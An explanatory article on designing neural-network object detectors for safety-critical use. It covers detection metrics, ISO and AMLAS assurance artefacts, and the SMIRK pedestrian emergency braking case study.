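# Designing and implementing a neural-network object detector so that its safety can be argued

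## Object detectors, safety lifecycles and safety cases

An object detector is a program that takes an image, or a frame from another sensor such as lidar, and returns a list of boxes, each with a class ("person", "truck", "stop sign") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Nearly all detectors today are neural networks. Engineers build them into cars that brake for pedestrians, machines that must stop when a worker comes near, and experimental systems that look for obstacles on a railway line or find the runway for a landing aircraft. A wrong output in these applications can hurt someone, so before the system goes into service, its developers have to persuade an assessor, and often a regulator, that it is safe enough.

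Safety engineers have long-standing methods for arguing that a system is safe, but they developed these methods for software that people write line by line. A neural-network detector's behaviour depends on millions of learned parameters, which no reviewer can read as they would read code. Much of the work of designing a detector for a safety-related task goes into dealing with this difference.

### One frame through the detector

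The numbers are the network's weights, the constants in a long chain of simple arithmetic. During training, a program feeds the network pictures in which people have drawn a box around every object and named it. The program adjusts the weights until the network's boxes come close to the ones people drew. After that the weights stay fixed, and the network applies the same arithmetic to every new frame.

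The frame first enters the backbone, a stack of layers that turns pixels into feature maps. A feature map is a coarse grid in which each cell holds numbers describing the patch of image beneath it. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) explain in *What's in the Black Box?* that developers usually take the backbone from a network that already classifies images well, rather than train one from scratch. The neck then combines feature maps of different coarseness so that the detector can detect both a pedestrian who fills half the frame and one who is thirty pixels tall. Finally, the head predicts a box and a set of class scores at every grid position. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe a current example in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, with a head that produces 8,400 candidate boxes for a 640-by-640-pixel image, one for each cell of three grids (80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20).

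Most of these candidate boxes cover background, such as road, sky or wall. The software discards every box that scores below a confidence threshold chosen by the developers. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same object, so a procedure called non-maximum suppression ranks them by score and deletes any box that overlaps heavily with a higher-scoring box of the same class. The software then outputs the boxes that remain.

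Detectors differ mainly in how they get from feature maps to candidates. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may hold an object, then classifies each region and refines its outline. A single-stage detector, such as RetinaNet or the YOLO family, skips the proposals and scores every position in one pass, which is faster but leaves far more background to reject. For a 640 by 480 image, Miller and colleagues count 163,206 candidates in RetinaNet and 1,000 in Faster R-CNN. Transformer detectors, starting with DETR, return a fixed-size set of predictions. Their training pairs each real object with exactly one prediction, so they need no step to suppress duplicates. Some later detectors combine these approaches. The single-stage YOLO26 has a default head that learns the same one-to-one pairing and returns at most 300 boxes without suppression. A second head still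 needs suppression and is usually slightly more accurate.

A real object can be lost at almost any of these steps. Miller and colleagues worked out which component lost each object that Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet missed in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. At a confidence threshold of 0.3, the two detectors missed 28.8% and 32.7% of objects. Both designs are old, so the causes are of more lasting interest than the rates. The component that adjusts the boxes caused only 2.5% and 0.1% of the misses. Classification scores caused 77.5% and 94%, mostly because the network put a well-placed box on the object but scored its contents as background. Those shares include about 7% of misses in which a badly placed box outscored a good one and suppression deleted the good one.

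### Counting errors

To count a detector's misses, we need a rule for when a box is correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose an annotator draws a box 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall around a pedestrian, and the detector returns a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. Each box has an area of 4,000 pixels. They share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the detector's box is 20 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 2,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU drops to 0.33.

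Most evaluations count a detection as correct if its box has the right class and an IoU above 0.5 with a real object that no other box has already matched. A missed detection (false negative) is a real object with no correct detection. A false detection (false positive) is a box that matches no real object or duplicates a match. The box that was 20 pixels off therefore counts as both a missed pedestrian and a false detection, although a car might well have braked for it anyway.

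The miss rate is the number of missed objects divided by the number of real ones. It depends heavily on the confidence threshold, so it means little unless the threshold is also given. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in European street scenes. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 increased ALFNet's miss rate from 7% to 61% and Cascade R-CNN's from 1% to 11%. However, a threshold of 0 also keeps every false box.

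A matching rate for false detections would be useful, but it has no natural denominator. In a blood test, the false-positive rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of healthy people tested, and an image has no equivalent of the healthy people. *False Detection (Positives and Negatives) in Object Detection* (2020) counts about 94 billion ways to pick two corner points in a 640 by 480 frame, and nearly every box they define should go undetected. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, call the number of such boxes infinite, which is fair if corners can fall between whole pixels. The evaluator therefore has to choose the denominator. If it were 94 billion, a detector that raised ten false alarms in every frame would have a false-positive rate of about a hundred-millionth of one percent.

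Evaluators use false positives per image instead. *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations, explains that radiologists who look for nodules or lesions do the same. *SecMLOps* (2026) notes that the measure is practical for driving because developers have to keep the number of false alarms per image under some ceiling. The standard summary for pedestrian detectors is the log-average miss rate, which is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine settings between 0.01 and 1 false positive per image.

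None of these counts separates a pedestrian across the square from one in front of the bumper. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, show that the usual benchmark sometimes leaves out a person standing directly in the car's path, because it selects pedestrians by the height and visible fraction of their boxes. They calculated that a car at 30 km/h needs about 22 metres to brake automatically, given 0.4 seconds of processing, a slippery surface and a small margin. A 1.7-metre pedestrian at that distance is about 190 pixels tall in their camera, so they separately count misses of clearly visible people who appear taller than that. Among false alarms, they single out "ghost" detections, boxes with no pedestrian anywhere near them, as the most disruptive to driving.

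Ceccarelli and Montecchi weighted each object by its distance, its course and the time to a possible collision. When they re-ranked nine detectors this way, the detector with the best ordinary score no longer came first in several settings. Missed detections generally matter more for safety, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also states, while false detections matter more for whether the vehicle is usable. This division is rough, because a false detection that makes a car brake hard on a motorway can also cause a crash.

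### The safety lifecycle

Whether a detector's miss rate is good enough depends on the rest of the system and where it operates. Engineers settle this through the safety lifecycle, an ordered series of activities that they usually draw as a V.

The left side of the V starts with a hazard analysis, which lists how the system could hurt someone, for example by running into a pedestrian or by braking without cause in front of a lorry. The safety requirements then state what the system must do about each hazard, and how reliably. The architecture divides those requirements among components such as the camera, the detector and the brake controller. Implementation is at the bottom of the V. On the right side, engineers test each component against its design, then the assembled system against the architecture, and finally the whole product against the original requirements and hazards. The National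 Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) divides the work on this side into verification, which means checking whether the team built the system correctly, and validation, which means checking whether it was the right system to build. The lifecycle then continues through operation and service to decommissioning.

Every requirement applies only under stated conditions of place, weather, light, speed and surrounding objects. These conditions make up the operating domain, known in the standards as the operational design domain (ODD). An automated motorway driving system, for example, might be meant only for daytime and good weather. Ideally it would recognise fog and not drive in it, but the National Academies point out that if it uses another learned component to recognise fog, that component will also make mistakes.

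Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) address different sources of harm from road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction, for example because a wire breaks, a memory cell flips or a programmer reverses a comparison. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but has functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in its specification or limits in what it can do. ISO has listed ISO 21448 for revision since October 2025.

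Khoshkdahan and colleagues give a good example of a functional insufficiency. Their detectors missed people seen from the side more often than others, and people seen from the side are often crossing the road. The detectors also missed people standing with their legs together more often than people in mid-stride, and hidden legs and hips raised the miss rate more than a hidden head did. No part of the detector had failed, so checking for broken parts would not have found the problem. A corrupted weight in memory could cause the same miss, but that would fall under ISO 26262. ISO counts a vehicle as acceptably safe only if neither faults nor functional insufficiencies leave an unreasonable risk, so a detector's designers have to address both.

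### The safety case, and the trace that breaks

The results of all this work go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An invented one, cut to three lines, could look like this:

Claim: on city streets in daylight, at up to 30 km/h, the car stops before it hits a pedestrian in its lane.

The argument is that the car can stop within 22 metres, and that the detector reliably finds pedestrians before they are that close, in every pose and lighting condition that the operating domain allows.

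Evidence: the braking calculation, miss rates for each pose and lighting condition, and the logs of trials on a test track.

A real safety case splits the claim into many smaller ones, each with its own argument and evidence. A reviewer could challenge even this three-line version. For example, "in every pose" needs separate figures for people seen from the side, because an average over all pedestrians would hide the weakness that Khoshkdahan and colleagues found. The items in the last line are design artefacts: documents, logs, model files and test records. Developers must produce these as they go, because many are hard to reconstruct afterwards.

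For conventional software, the most useful artefact is often the trace from a requirement to the code and tests. For example, a reviewer can take the requirement that the brakes must engage when the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds and follow it through the design document to a function, the line that makes the comparison, and the test that exercises that line. The reviewer can then see whether the line is wrong.

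A reviewer can trace a detector's requirements down to "find pedestrians within 22 metres", but below that there are only the network's weights. Jocher and colleagues give 2.6 million parameters for YOLO11n, a very small detector, and no subset of them is the part that handles crouching people. Reviewing the code that runs in the car does not help either, because the code would be identical if the network had learned to find cats. According to the National Academies, a learned component has a set of training examples instead of a written functional specification. Such a specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible image, so safety depends on the assumption that the network behaves sensibly between the examples. This assumption is sometimes wrong. For example, one system that distinguished bears from dogs was relying on the snow behind the bears.

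Some of the information a reviewer needs is in the training program, which a trace from requirement to product would not normally include. Jocher and colleagues explain that in many YOLO detectors, an object smaller than the spacing of the finest grid can have no candidate position inside its box during training. The network then learns nothing from that object, even if it is labelled carefully. A developer could collect thousands of pictures of distant pedestrians to meet a requirement, and the rule that assigns candidate positions to objects could still drop the smallest pedestrians. YOLO26 changes this rule. Retraining can also undermine the safety argument. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that fine-tuning a network for a new task alters its weights and so makes earlier validation of it obsolete.

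Ullrich and colleagues conclude that assurance has to shift its focus from code to data, with developers stating their assumptions about the training and operating data and testing them throughout the system's life. This seems right but incomplete. Developers can still trace a requirement to a dataset and then to a test result, but the trace is limited because the result shows only how the detector behaved on the test images. Its behavior on other images has to be inferred.

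The design therefore has to make the detector's behaviour analysable by other means. Developers can choose a network whose intermediate results let them trace where an object was lost, as Miller and colleagues did with Faster R-CNN. That method covers detectors that start from a fixed grid of boxes, and its extension to transformers was left for later work. Developers can also add a runtime monitor, a component that checks the detector in operation and signals when its output should not be trusted. They can give the same safety task to a second channel, such as a radar or a light curtain, or narrow the operating domain until the remaining cases are few enough to test.

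The evidence for the value of these measures is very uneven. Standards record what a committee of practitioners agreed a careful developer should do and document, but they do not show that a detector built that way is safe. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) says that applications vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. Worked safety cases, such as the one for the SMIRK pedestrian braking system, show that a team can carry the argument through from hazard to test record, and where the argument was hard to support. Each covers one system in one operating domain and is usually written by the people who built it.

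Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a single design choice, which a worked case rarely does, but their results may not transfer to other data. When Miller and colleagues moved from COCO to images that robots had taken underground, the share of misses caused by mistaking objects for background rose to between 83% and 95%. A remedy chosen on COCO to address the other causes would therefore have done little to reduce misses on the underground images.

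A proof is certain if its assumptions hold, but the properties that can currently be proved of a large network are narrow, such as that changing each pixel by less than some small amount will not alter the output. Nobody has a formal definition of "there is a car in this image", so nobody can prove that a detector finds every car. Probabilistic arguments cover more properties but depend on assumptions about how errors occur, which may be false. Field observation, from accidents, road tests and the accounts of working engineers, covers the conditions that matter, though serious failures are rare and the reports are patchy. It is also the only way to check some assumptions. According to the National Academies, for example, nobody can test before deployment whether the unfamiliar objects used to evaluate a monitor resemble those that will appear on the road.

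## What standards and guidance ask the design stage to produce

No single document lists everything a developer has to produce while designing a detector. Car makers work with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and since December 2024 with ISO/PAS 8800, which extends both to artificial intelligence. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covers AI in safety functions in any industry. The most detailed account of what to write down while training a model is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), developed by researchers at the University of York.

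These documents differ in how binding they are. A requirement worded with "shall" binds anyone who claims conformity, while a technical report or an annex marked "informative" only offers advice. AMLAS is binding only if a customer or regulator insists on it. All of these documents record expert judgement. Testing whether they lead to detectors that miss fewer people would require comparing teams that follow them with teams that do not.

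### From the road to a testable number

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out AMLAS in six stages: scoping, requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. Each stage has its own artefacts and an argument pattern, a template for one part of the safety case with blanks for project details. The patterns are diagrams in which a broad claim branches into narrower ones until each is supported by evidence. The team works through the stages alongside development and often returns to an early stage after a bad result in a late one.

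Their running example is a car that must recognise stop signs. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) uses the same example to illustrate ISO/PAS 8800 for BSI, the British standards body. Hawkins co-wrote AMLAS and sits on the BSI committee that follows ISO's work in this area, so the close match between the two documents does not independently support either.

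In the first stage, the team describes the detector's task, the vehicle around it and the operating domain, and works out which safety requirements fall on the detector. It starts from the number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles that would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and estimates how many signs the car will meet. The camera takes many frames of each sign, so one missed frame does not mean a missed sign. The car's speed and braking distance determine how early the detection has to come. The example ends up with three requirements:

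- The detector finds stop signs on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- It reports a stop sign that does not exist in less than 1% of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The figures are illustrative, and neither document shows the calculation behind them. If the 95% is an average over all frames, a detector could miss one sign in twenty completely and still pass, provided it found the others in every frame. At 30 frames per second, the second requirement allows a false stop sign about every three seconds, which is tolerable only if later software waits for several detections before it brakes. Hawkins words this requirement differently: where there is no sign, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This presumably means that the detector must report no sign in more than 99% of frames,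 although read literally it permits false detections in up to 99% of them.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. The paper argues that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, but that neither standard provides a way to do this. ISO 26262 calls for engineers to fix every error they find, which is impossible for a perception system because it will always miss some things. ISO 21448 suggests the breakdown for Level 3 and above but is vague about the method. This gap matters less at lower levels of automation, where a supervising driver can catch many failures. BMW's team developed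 its own method, which estimates the uncertainty in each component and simulates the whole vehicle.

ISO partly concedes the point. The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 places hazard and risk analysis outside the document's scope and leaves them to vehicle-level work under other standards, so the disagreement is about whether those other standards are adequate. The traffic-sign example gives the objection some support, because it takes its 95% figure from the system safety process without showing how it was derived. ISO/PAS 8800 does require developers to report any part of the input space in which the detector falls short, and Hawkins suggests that the vehicle's engineers might then restrict the car to driving in fog below a certain level. This lets a team correct a target it cannot meet, but does not help it calculate the original target.

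The second stage of AMLAS turns the three requirements into terms a machine-learning team can measure. Both documents use mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of returned boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. Varying the confidence threshold traces a curve of precision against recall. Average precision is the area under that curve, and mAP is its mean over all classes. The example requires at least 0.90 for stop signs.

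Meeting this figure does not guarantee that a detector meets the requirements from the first stage. For example, if every stop sign in a set of test frames is within 80 metres and a detector finds 90% of them with no false alarms, its average precision is 0.90. It passes, although the requirement was to find signs in 95% of frames. Both documents state that the team has to justify the mAP threshold. For the position requirement, they propose showing that a box bad enough to violate the mAP requirement also violates the 1.2-metre limit. The team needs to show the converse, that a box outside the 1.2-metre limit would also fail the mAP test, because otherwise a detector could pass while putting signs in the wrong place. It would be safer to test the detector directly against the three original requirements, at the confidence threshold that the car will use, and to report mAP as an extra.

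Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise metrics among the open questions about AMLAS. TR 5469 describes the same difficulty with pedestrians. A goal of detecting all pedestrians is easy to write, but listing every case it should include, such as a person in a wheelchair, is hard. Older standards for person-detecting sensors avoid the problem with requirements such as a certain number of pixels returning a value within a stated tolerance.

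### Data that meets the wording

The detector must also reach the required mAP across 1,728 combinations of conditions, which come from four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. In the third stage, the team writes matching requirements for the data. The data must be relevant (similar to what the car's camera will see), accurately labelled, balanced between classes, and complete (covering the listed conditions).

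The example's completeness requirement is that the data include samples of "each viable combination" of conditions. One picture of every combination for each of the 43 sign classes would take 74,304 images, and the dataset in Hawkins has about 52,000. Many combinations hardly ever occur, such as strong glare in thick fog, so the amount of data the team must collect depends largely on which combinations it counts as viable. The example gives no method for deciding this. The team in the example found too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic ones.

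The images came from Germany, although the car is meant for British roads. The team therefore deleted signs that Britain does not use. This meets the requirement that every sign in the data be British, but the data still lacks any British signs that were not photographed in Germany. The team also had too few images of signs warning about particular kinds of wildlife, so it merged them into one class, which balances the class sizes but adds no images. Either decision might be harmless for stop signs, but a reviewer can only judge this if the team records what it did and why in the data generation log.

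The team divides the data into three sets. Developers train and tune with the development data, compare finished candidates on the internal test data, and never see the verification data, which other people collect.

### Justifying the model

Most of the detector's design happens in the fourth stage, model learning. The team trains a series of candidate models, tests them and selects one. It has to produce the model, a model development log, the internal test results and a completed argument.

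The log covers every training cycle. It records each decision about the network's structure, the training method or the hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before training), and the reason for it. Teams will consider cost, speed and whether they can reuse the model elsewhere, as well as safety. Paterson and colleagues accept this, but expect the team to show that the resulting decisions do not compromise the safety requirements.

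For the stop-sign detector, the log would start with the type of model. The team chooses YOLO because others have used it successfully for perception in autonomous driving, and notes its known drawbacks, including that object detectors often generalise poorly to open-ended settings such as public roads. A second entry explains that training starts from the weights of a network built for an autonomous truck because the road scenes are similar and starting from scratch would take far more computation. Further entries cover mix-up, which trains the network on blends of two images, and a schedule that changes the learning rate during training. They include the improvement the team observed. If nobody has combined the techniques before, the team has to show that they still work together.

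Training involves randomness, so every run produces a different model. The team discards the candidates that fail the internal test and compares the rest by their missed and false detections. It then picks a Pareto-optimal model, meaning one that no other candidate beats on one kind of error without being worse on the other. Several models may qualify. The log must explain the final choice by what each kind of error would do to the vehicle. (In Hawkins' version the team plots mAP instead, but a single score cannot show this trade-off.)

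The argument pattern for the stage connects these records to the safety case:

- The development of the model is sufficient, given constraints such as cost and computing resources.
  - The selected model meets its safety requirements on the internal test data. *Evidence: internal test results, with a justification of why they show this.*
  - The development approach is sufficient.
    - The type of model is appropriate. *Evidence: development log.*
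    - The parameters are appropriate. *Evidence: development log.*
    - The development process is appropriate. *Evidence: development log.*

Three of the four lowest-level claims therefore rest on a log that the developers write about their own decisions. A good log lets a reviewer see which alternatives the team considered and what it knew at the time. It can show that a decision was right only if the entries contain measurements, and the reason given for choosing YOLO contains none.

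A more useful entry would address the 80-metre requirement. In a camera like the one Feifel and colleagues used for pedestrians, a stop sign 75 centimetres across is about 23 pixels wide at that distance. Resizing the frame from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide shrinks the sign to under 8 pixels, less than the spacing of the finest grid in YOLO26. Many earlier YOLO versions can ignore objects that small during training. The sign's size after resizing and the miss rate at that size would be much better evidence of whether the model type is appropriate than its use in other driving projects. The truck weights need similar care, because the truck's own test results are weak evidence about the retrained detector.

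### Verification and deployment

When developers pick the best of many candidate models, part of its score on the internal test data is usually due to luck. This is one reason AMLAS keeps its fifth stage, verification, independent of the developers. The verification data deliberately includes a disproportionate number of difficult cases, such as an obscured sign in fog and poor light.

The example also tests the detector in simulated fog. The team adds artificial haze to the images in steps and finds the point where mAP drops below 0.90. Hawkins reports that the selected model stays at or above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. This is useful for comparing models, but the safety case must state what 0.5 means on a road, for example as a visibility in metres. The stated aim was to show that the detector finds signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver, but the test as described involves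 no drivers.

In the sixth stage, the team records all its assumptions about the vehicle's computer, camera and software libraries, and about the kind of images the detector will receive, in a deployment assumptions log. It then checks these assumptions and repeats the verification on the target hardware, because converting the model to run there can change its output. Monitoring continues in service. One team used AMLAS to assess an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer. When doctors began to use the system, new hazards emerged, including correct diagnoses that came with incomplete maps of the diseased tissue, and the team had to return to the hazard analysis.

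Teams have also applied AMLAS to a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, to wildfire alerts from satellites and to SMIRK's pedestrian braking. These cases show that teams can follow the method outside a classroom example, but none includes a comparison with similar teams that worked without it. Paterson and colleagues say they are still evaluating how feasible and effective it is.

### Which parts count as AI

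ISO/PAS 8800 starts from the AI system, which can include more than the neural network. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), a study of software that estimates battery charge, explains how the components are divided between standards. Each component is either an AI model, such as a trained network with its weights, or pre- or post-processing. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a whole and the models inside it, while ISO 26262 still covers conventional pre- and post-processing.

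In the traffic-sign system, pre-processing evens out the lighting, removes noise and resizes the image. It can also reject a frame that is too dark or comes from a damaged sensor, and the vehicle can then switch to a safe state. Pre-processing and non-maximum suppression are both ordinary code, which a reviewer can trace from requirement to line. A detector that learns to return one box per object, as YOLO26 does by default, replaces the suppression code with learned weights, which a normal code review can't check. The change may still be worth making, because suppression code can pass review and still lose real objects.

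For the design phase, Hawkins lists what ISO/PAS 8800 requires. Developers must:

- justify that the chosen AI technology is capable of meeting the safety requirements, and allocate those requirements to components;
- define architectural measures, development measures or both, so that the components meet their requirements and their remaining errors cause less risk;
- support the effectiveness of the chosen combination with an argument;
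- analyse the safety of the system's outputs and, where reasonably practicable, of the parts of its architecture;
- identify how the development environment differs from the computer in the vehicle, and assess whether the differences affect safety.

Architectural measures change what surrounds the model, for example by adding a second channel, while development measures change how the team builds the model. An annex in the August 2024 draft of ISO's *Road vehicles* lists many of both, including redundancy, robust training, calibration of confidence scores, saliency maps (which highlight the pixels that influenced an output) and monitoring of the environment. The annex is informative, so a team may use none of these measures if it can defend that choice. Hawkins' example concentrates on data and development measures and includes few architectural measures beyond the filter for bad frames.

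TR 5469 gives architecture more weight, because its classification depends on what the AI does in the system. Usage level A1 covers AI that can make decisions within a safety-related system, such as a detector that triggers the brakes. A2 covers AI that makes no decisions in such a system, such as a network used for diagnostics. B1 and B2 make the same distinction for AI that engineers use only during development. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D, the AI is separated well enough that it cannot affect the safety function.

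A designer can change the level without changing the network. For example, a factory robot may have to stop when a worker comes near. If the detector gives the stop command, it is at level A1. If a light curtain stops the robot and the detector only slows it earlier, so that the curtain has to act less often, the detector is arguably at level C.

The second part of the classification sorts the technology into three classes. Technology is in Class I if existing functional safety standards are enough to develop and review it. It is in Class II if those standards are not enough but developers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk far enough. It is in Class III if nobody knows of such methods. Parts of a single detector can fall into different classes. The software libraries that run it may be in Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be in Class II or III.

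For Class II technology at levels A1 to C, TR 5469 calls for an "appropriate set of requirements", and for Class III it states that none is known. Whether a detector falls in Class II or Class III therefore determines whether it can perform a safety function at all, and a team has to decide this by judging whether its own methods are good enough. The scheme restricts detectors that keep learning in service to level D. ISO/PAS 8800 does not use these levels and classes, although ISO states that its guidance is relevant to uses at levels A1, A2 and C.

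### The artefacts in one place

The table lists the main design artefacts. The details in the second column come from Hawkins' traffic-sign example where it supplies them.

| Artefact | Content | Claim it supports | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input space definition | Operating domain, plus the size, resolution and format of the camera images | The other claims apply to these stated conditions | ISO/PAS 8800; AMLAS stage 1 (as an environment description) |
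| AI safety requirements | mAP of at least 0.90 for stop signs, across the listed levels of rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage | The model's targets reflect what the vehicle needs | ISO/PAS 8800; AMLAS stage 2 |
| Dataset requirements | Only British signs; equal numbers per sign; boxes that enclose the whole sign even if something hides part of it | Data that meets them can produce a safe enough model | ISO/PAS 8800; AMLAS stage 3 |
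| Data generation log and validation results | About 52,000 German images in 43 classes; 20% of each class kept for internal tests; synthetic images for heavy rain | The data meets its requirements | AMLAS stage 3; ISO/PAS 8800 (as dataset lifecycle evidence) |
| AI system architecture | Pre-processing that can reject bad frames, then box finding, then classification | The design limits the risk from the model's errors | ISO/PAS 8800 |
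| Model development log | Reasons for YOLO, the truck weights, mix-up, the learning-rate schedule and the final choice of model | The model type, parameters and process are appropriate | AMLAS stage 4 |
| Internal test results | Scores of the candidates against the performance and robustness requirements | The selected model meets its requirements on data kept out of training | AMLAS stage 4 |
| Verification report | mAP stays at 0.90 or above up to a haze level of 0.5 | The model meets its requirements on independent data | ISO/PAS 8800; AMLAS stage 5 |
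| Known insufficiencies | Conditions in which the detector falls short, such as dense fog | Vehicle engineers can compensate or restrict the operating domain | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Deployment assumptions log | Target computer, sensors, software libraries and expected inputs | The model remains safe enough in the real vehicle | AMLAS stage 6 |
| Record of the learning process | Training, validation and test data, and changes to product and process | Later phases and reviewers can check the work | TR 5469 (advice only) |

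### Drafts, annexes and aviation

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are turning TR 5469 into a three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The first part matters most to developers because it will contain requirements, whereas TR 5469 only gives advice. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project record for that part, describes it as a companion to existing functional safety standards. The second part gives guidance, and the third gives examples. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for the second part, a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, so a team that uses an example from it should record which version it used.

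Teams that already have a functional safety process may prefer to extend it. SAFEXPLAIN's *AI-FSM* (2024), from an EU-funded research project, is an annex to conventional functional safety management. It keeps the V-shaped lifecycle and adds the phases needed when a system includes AI.

In aviation, learning assurance is the planned work by which developers show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency set out objectives for it in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, in March 2024. The paper extends the V-shaped development process into a W, in which the team first trains and verifies a model, then implements it on the aircraft's computer and verifies it again. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, joined to write an industry standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. One of the standard's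 artefacts is a description of the trained model for the engineers who implement it.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) checks nine standards, reports and laws against five weaknesses of neural networks: poor generalisation, heavy demand for computing power, opacity, sensitivity to small input changes, and implausible outputs such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air. It concludes that the documents do not fully cover these weaknesses. The comparison records only whether a document addresses a weakness, and a document can discuss robustness at length without specifying how robust a detector must be.

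### How much is sufficient

Much in these documents depends on what counts as "sufficient". ISO/PAS 8800 requires "sufficient measures" to ensure that AI components meet their safety requirements and to reduce the risk from their errors, but it sets no threshold for either. Test cases must "adequately" verify the requirements, and the justification for refined requirements must show that they are "reasonable". In AMLAS, the top claims about the data and the model's development are that each is sufficient. TR 5469 leaves the same question open by referring to an "appropriate" set of requirements.

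A universal miss rate would be too strict for some detection tasks or too lax for others. A detector that sees a stop sign in a hundred successive frames can safely miss it in some of them, but one that must spot a child stepping out from behind a van may have only a few frames to work with. The drawback of letting developers choose the thresholds is that they set the standard by which an assessor will judge them. They can make their choices more credible by writing down each threshold, and the reason for it, before they see the test results.

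One data requirement in Hawkins is that the images be "sufficiently representative" of those from the car's own camera, and a footnote explains that this includes where the camera is mounted. The team used a different camera and accepted its images because its performance was comparable and its resolution identical. The otherwise careful example does not mention where that camera was mounted.

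## A complete worked case: the SMIRK pedestrian braking system

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. The Swedish research institute RISE and several engineering companies built it to find out what a complete safety case for a learned detector would contain. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published the requirements, the data specification, the reasons for the design, the test results, a log of known errors and the argument that connects them. They worked through all six AMLAS stages and produced the 34 artefacts the method prescribes. They believe they were the first to do this without involving any of the method's inventors.

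SMIRK's detector, YOLOv5, is now several generations old, and the team used a draft of ISO 21448, but the case remains useful because outsiders can check so much of it. SMIRK's code, trained model and documents are public, though AI Sweden gives only its partners access to the images, under a non-commercial licence. According to AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets*, other open driving systems, such as OpenPilot and Baidu Apollo, publish their code but not the underlying models and datasets.

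### One pedestrian on an empty road

The SMIRK team chose a simple, narrow operating domain so that it could finish the whole safety case. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane asphalt road with clear markings, through open green fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

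A radar tracks whatever is ahead of the car. When the time to collision falls below four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to the detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a runtime monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data. A rule engine then applies common-sense checks, such as whether the pedestrian is on the ground. If the detection passes both the monitor and the rule engine, the car brakes as hard as it can.

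The detector, the monitor and the rule engine can each prevent braking, but none of them can start it alone. Adding the monitor can therefore only reduce false braking, and can only increase the number of missed pedestrians. The hazard analysis gives a reason to accept this. The team rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but noted that the driver can still brake. They rated false braking as possibly fatal and almost impossible for the driver to counteract. The rating for false braking is odd for a road with no other traffic, where nobody can run into the car from behind. It makes more sense for the busier roads that a later version might use.

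The monitor was also what the researchers had set out to study. Borg, Bui and colleagues explain in *Public Report SMILE III* that SMIRK came out of the third project in a series. The first project recommended a monitor of this kind, which they call a "safety cage", and the second tested several versions in simulators. A team without that history might have considered other ways to reduce false braking, such as training the detector on more objects that are not people.

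### From one sentence to numbers and images

SMIRK's top safety requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues split this into two requirements. The "if" became a requirement to identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the time to collision is below four seconds. The "only if" became a requirement to reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data. This second requirement is narrower than the original "only if", because an object that closely resembles the pedestrians in the training data could also make the car brake unnecessarily.

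The team then set measurable limits for objects on a collision course:

- The component identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
- It misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It produces at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres.
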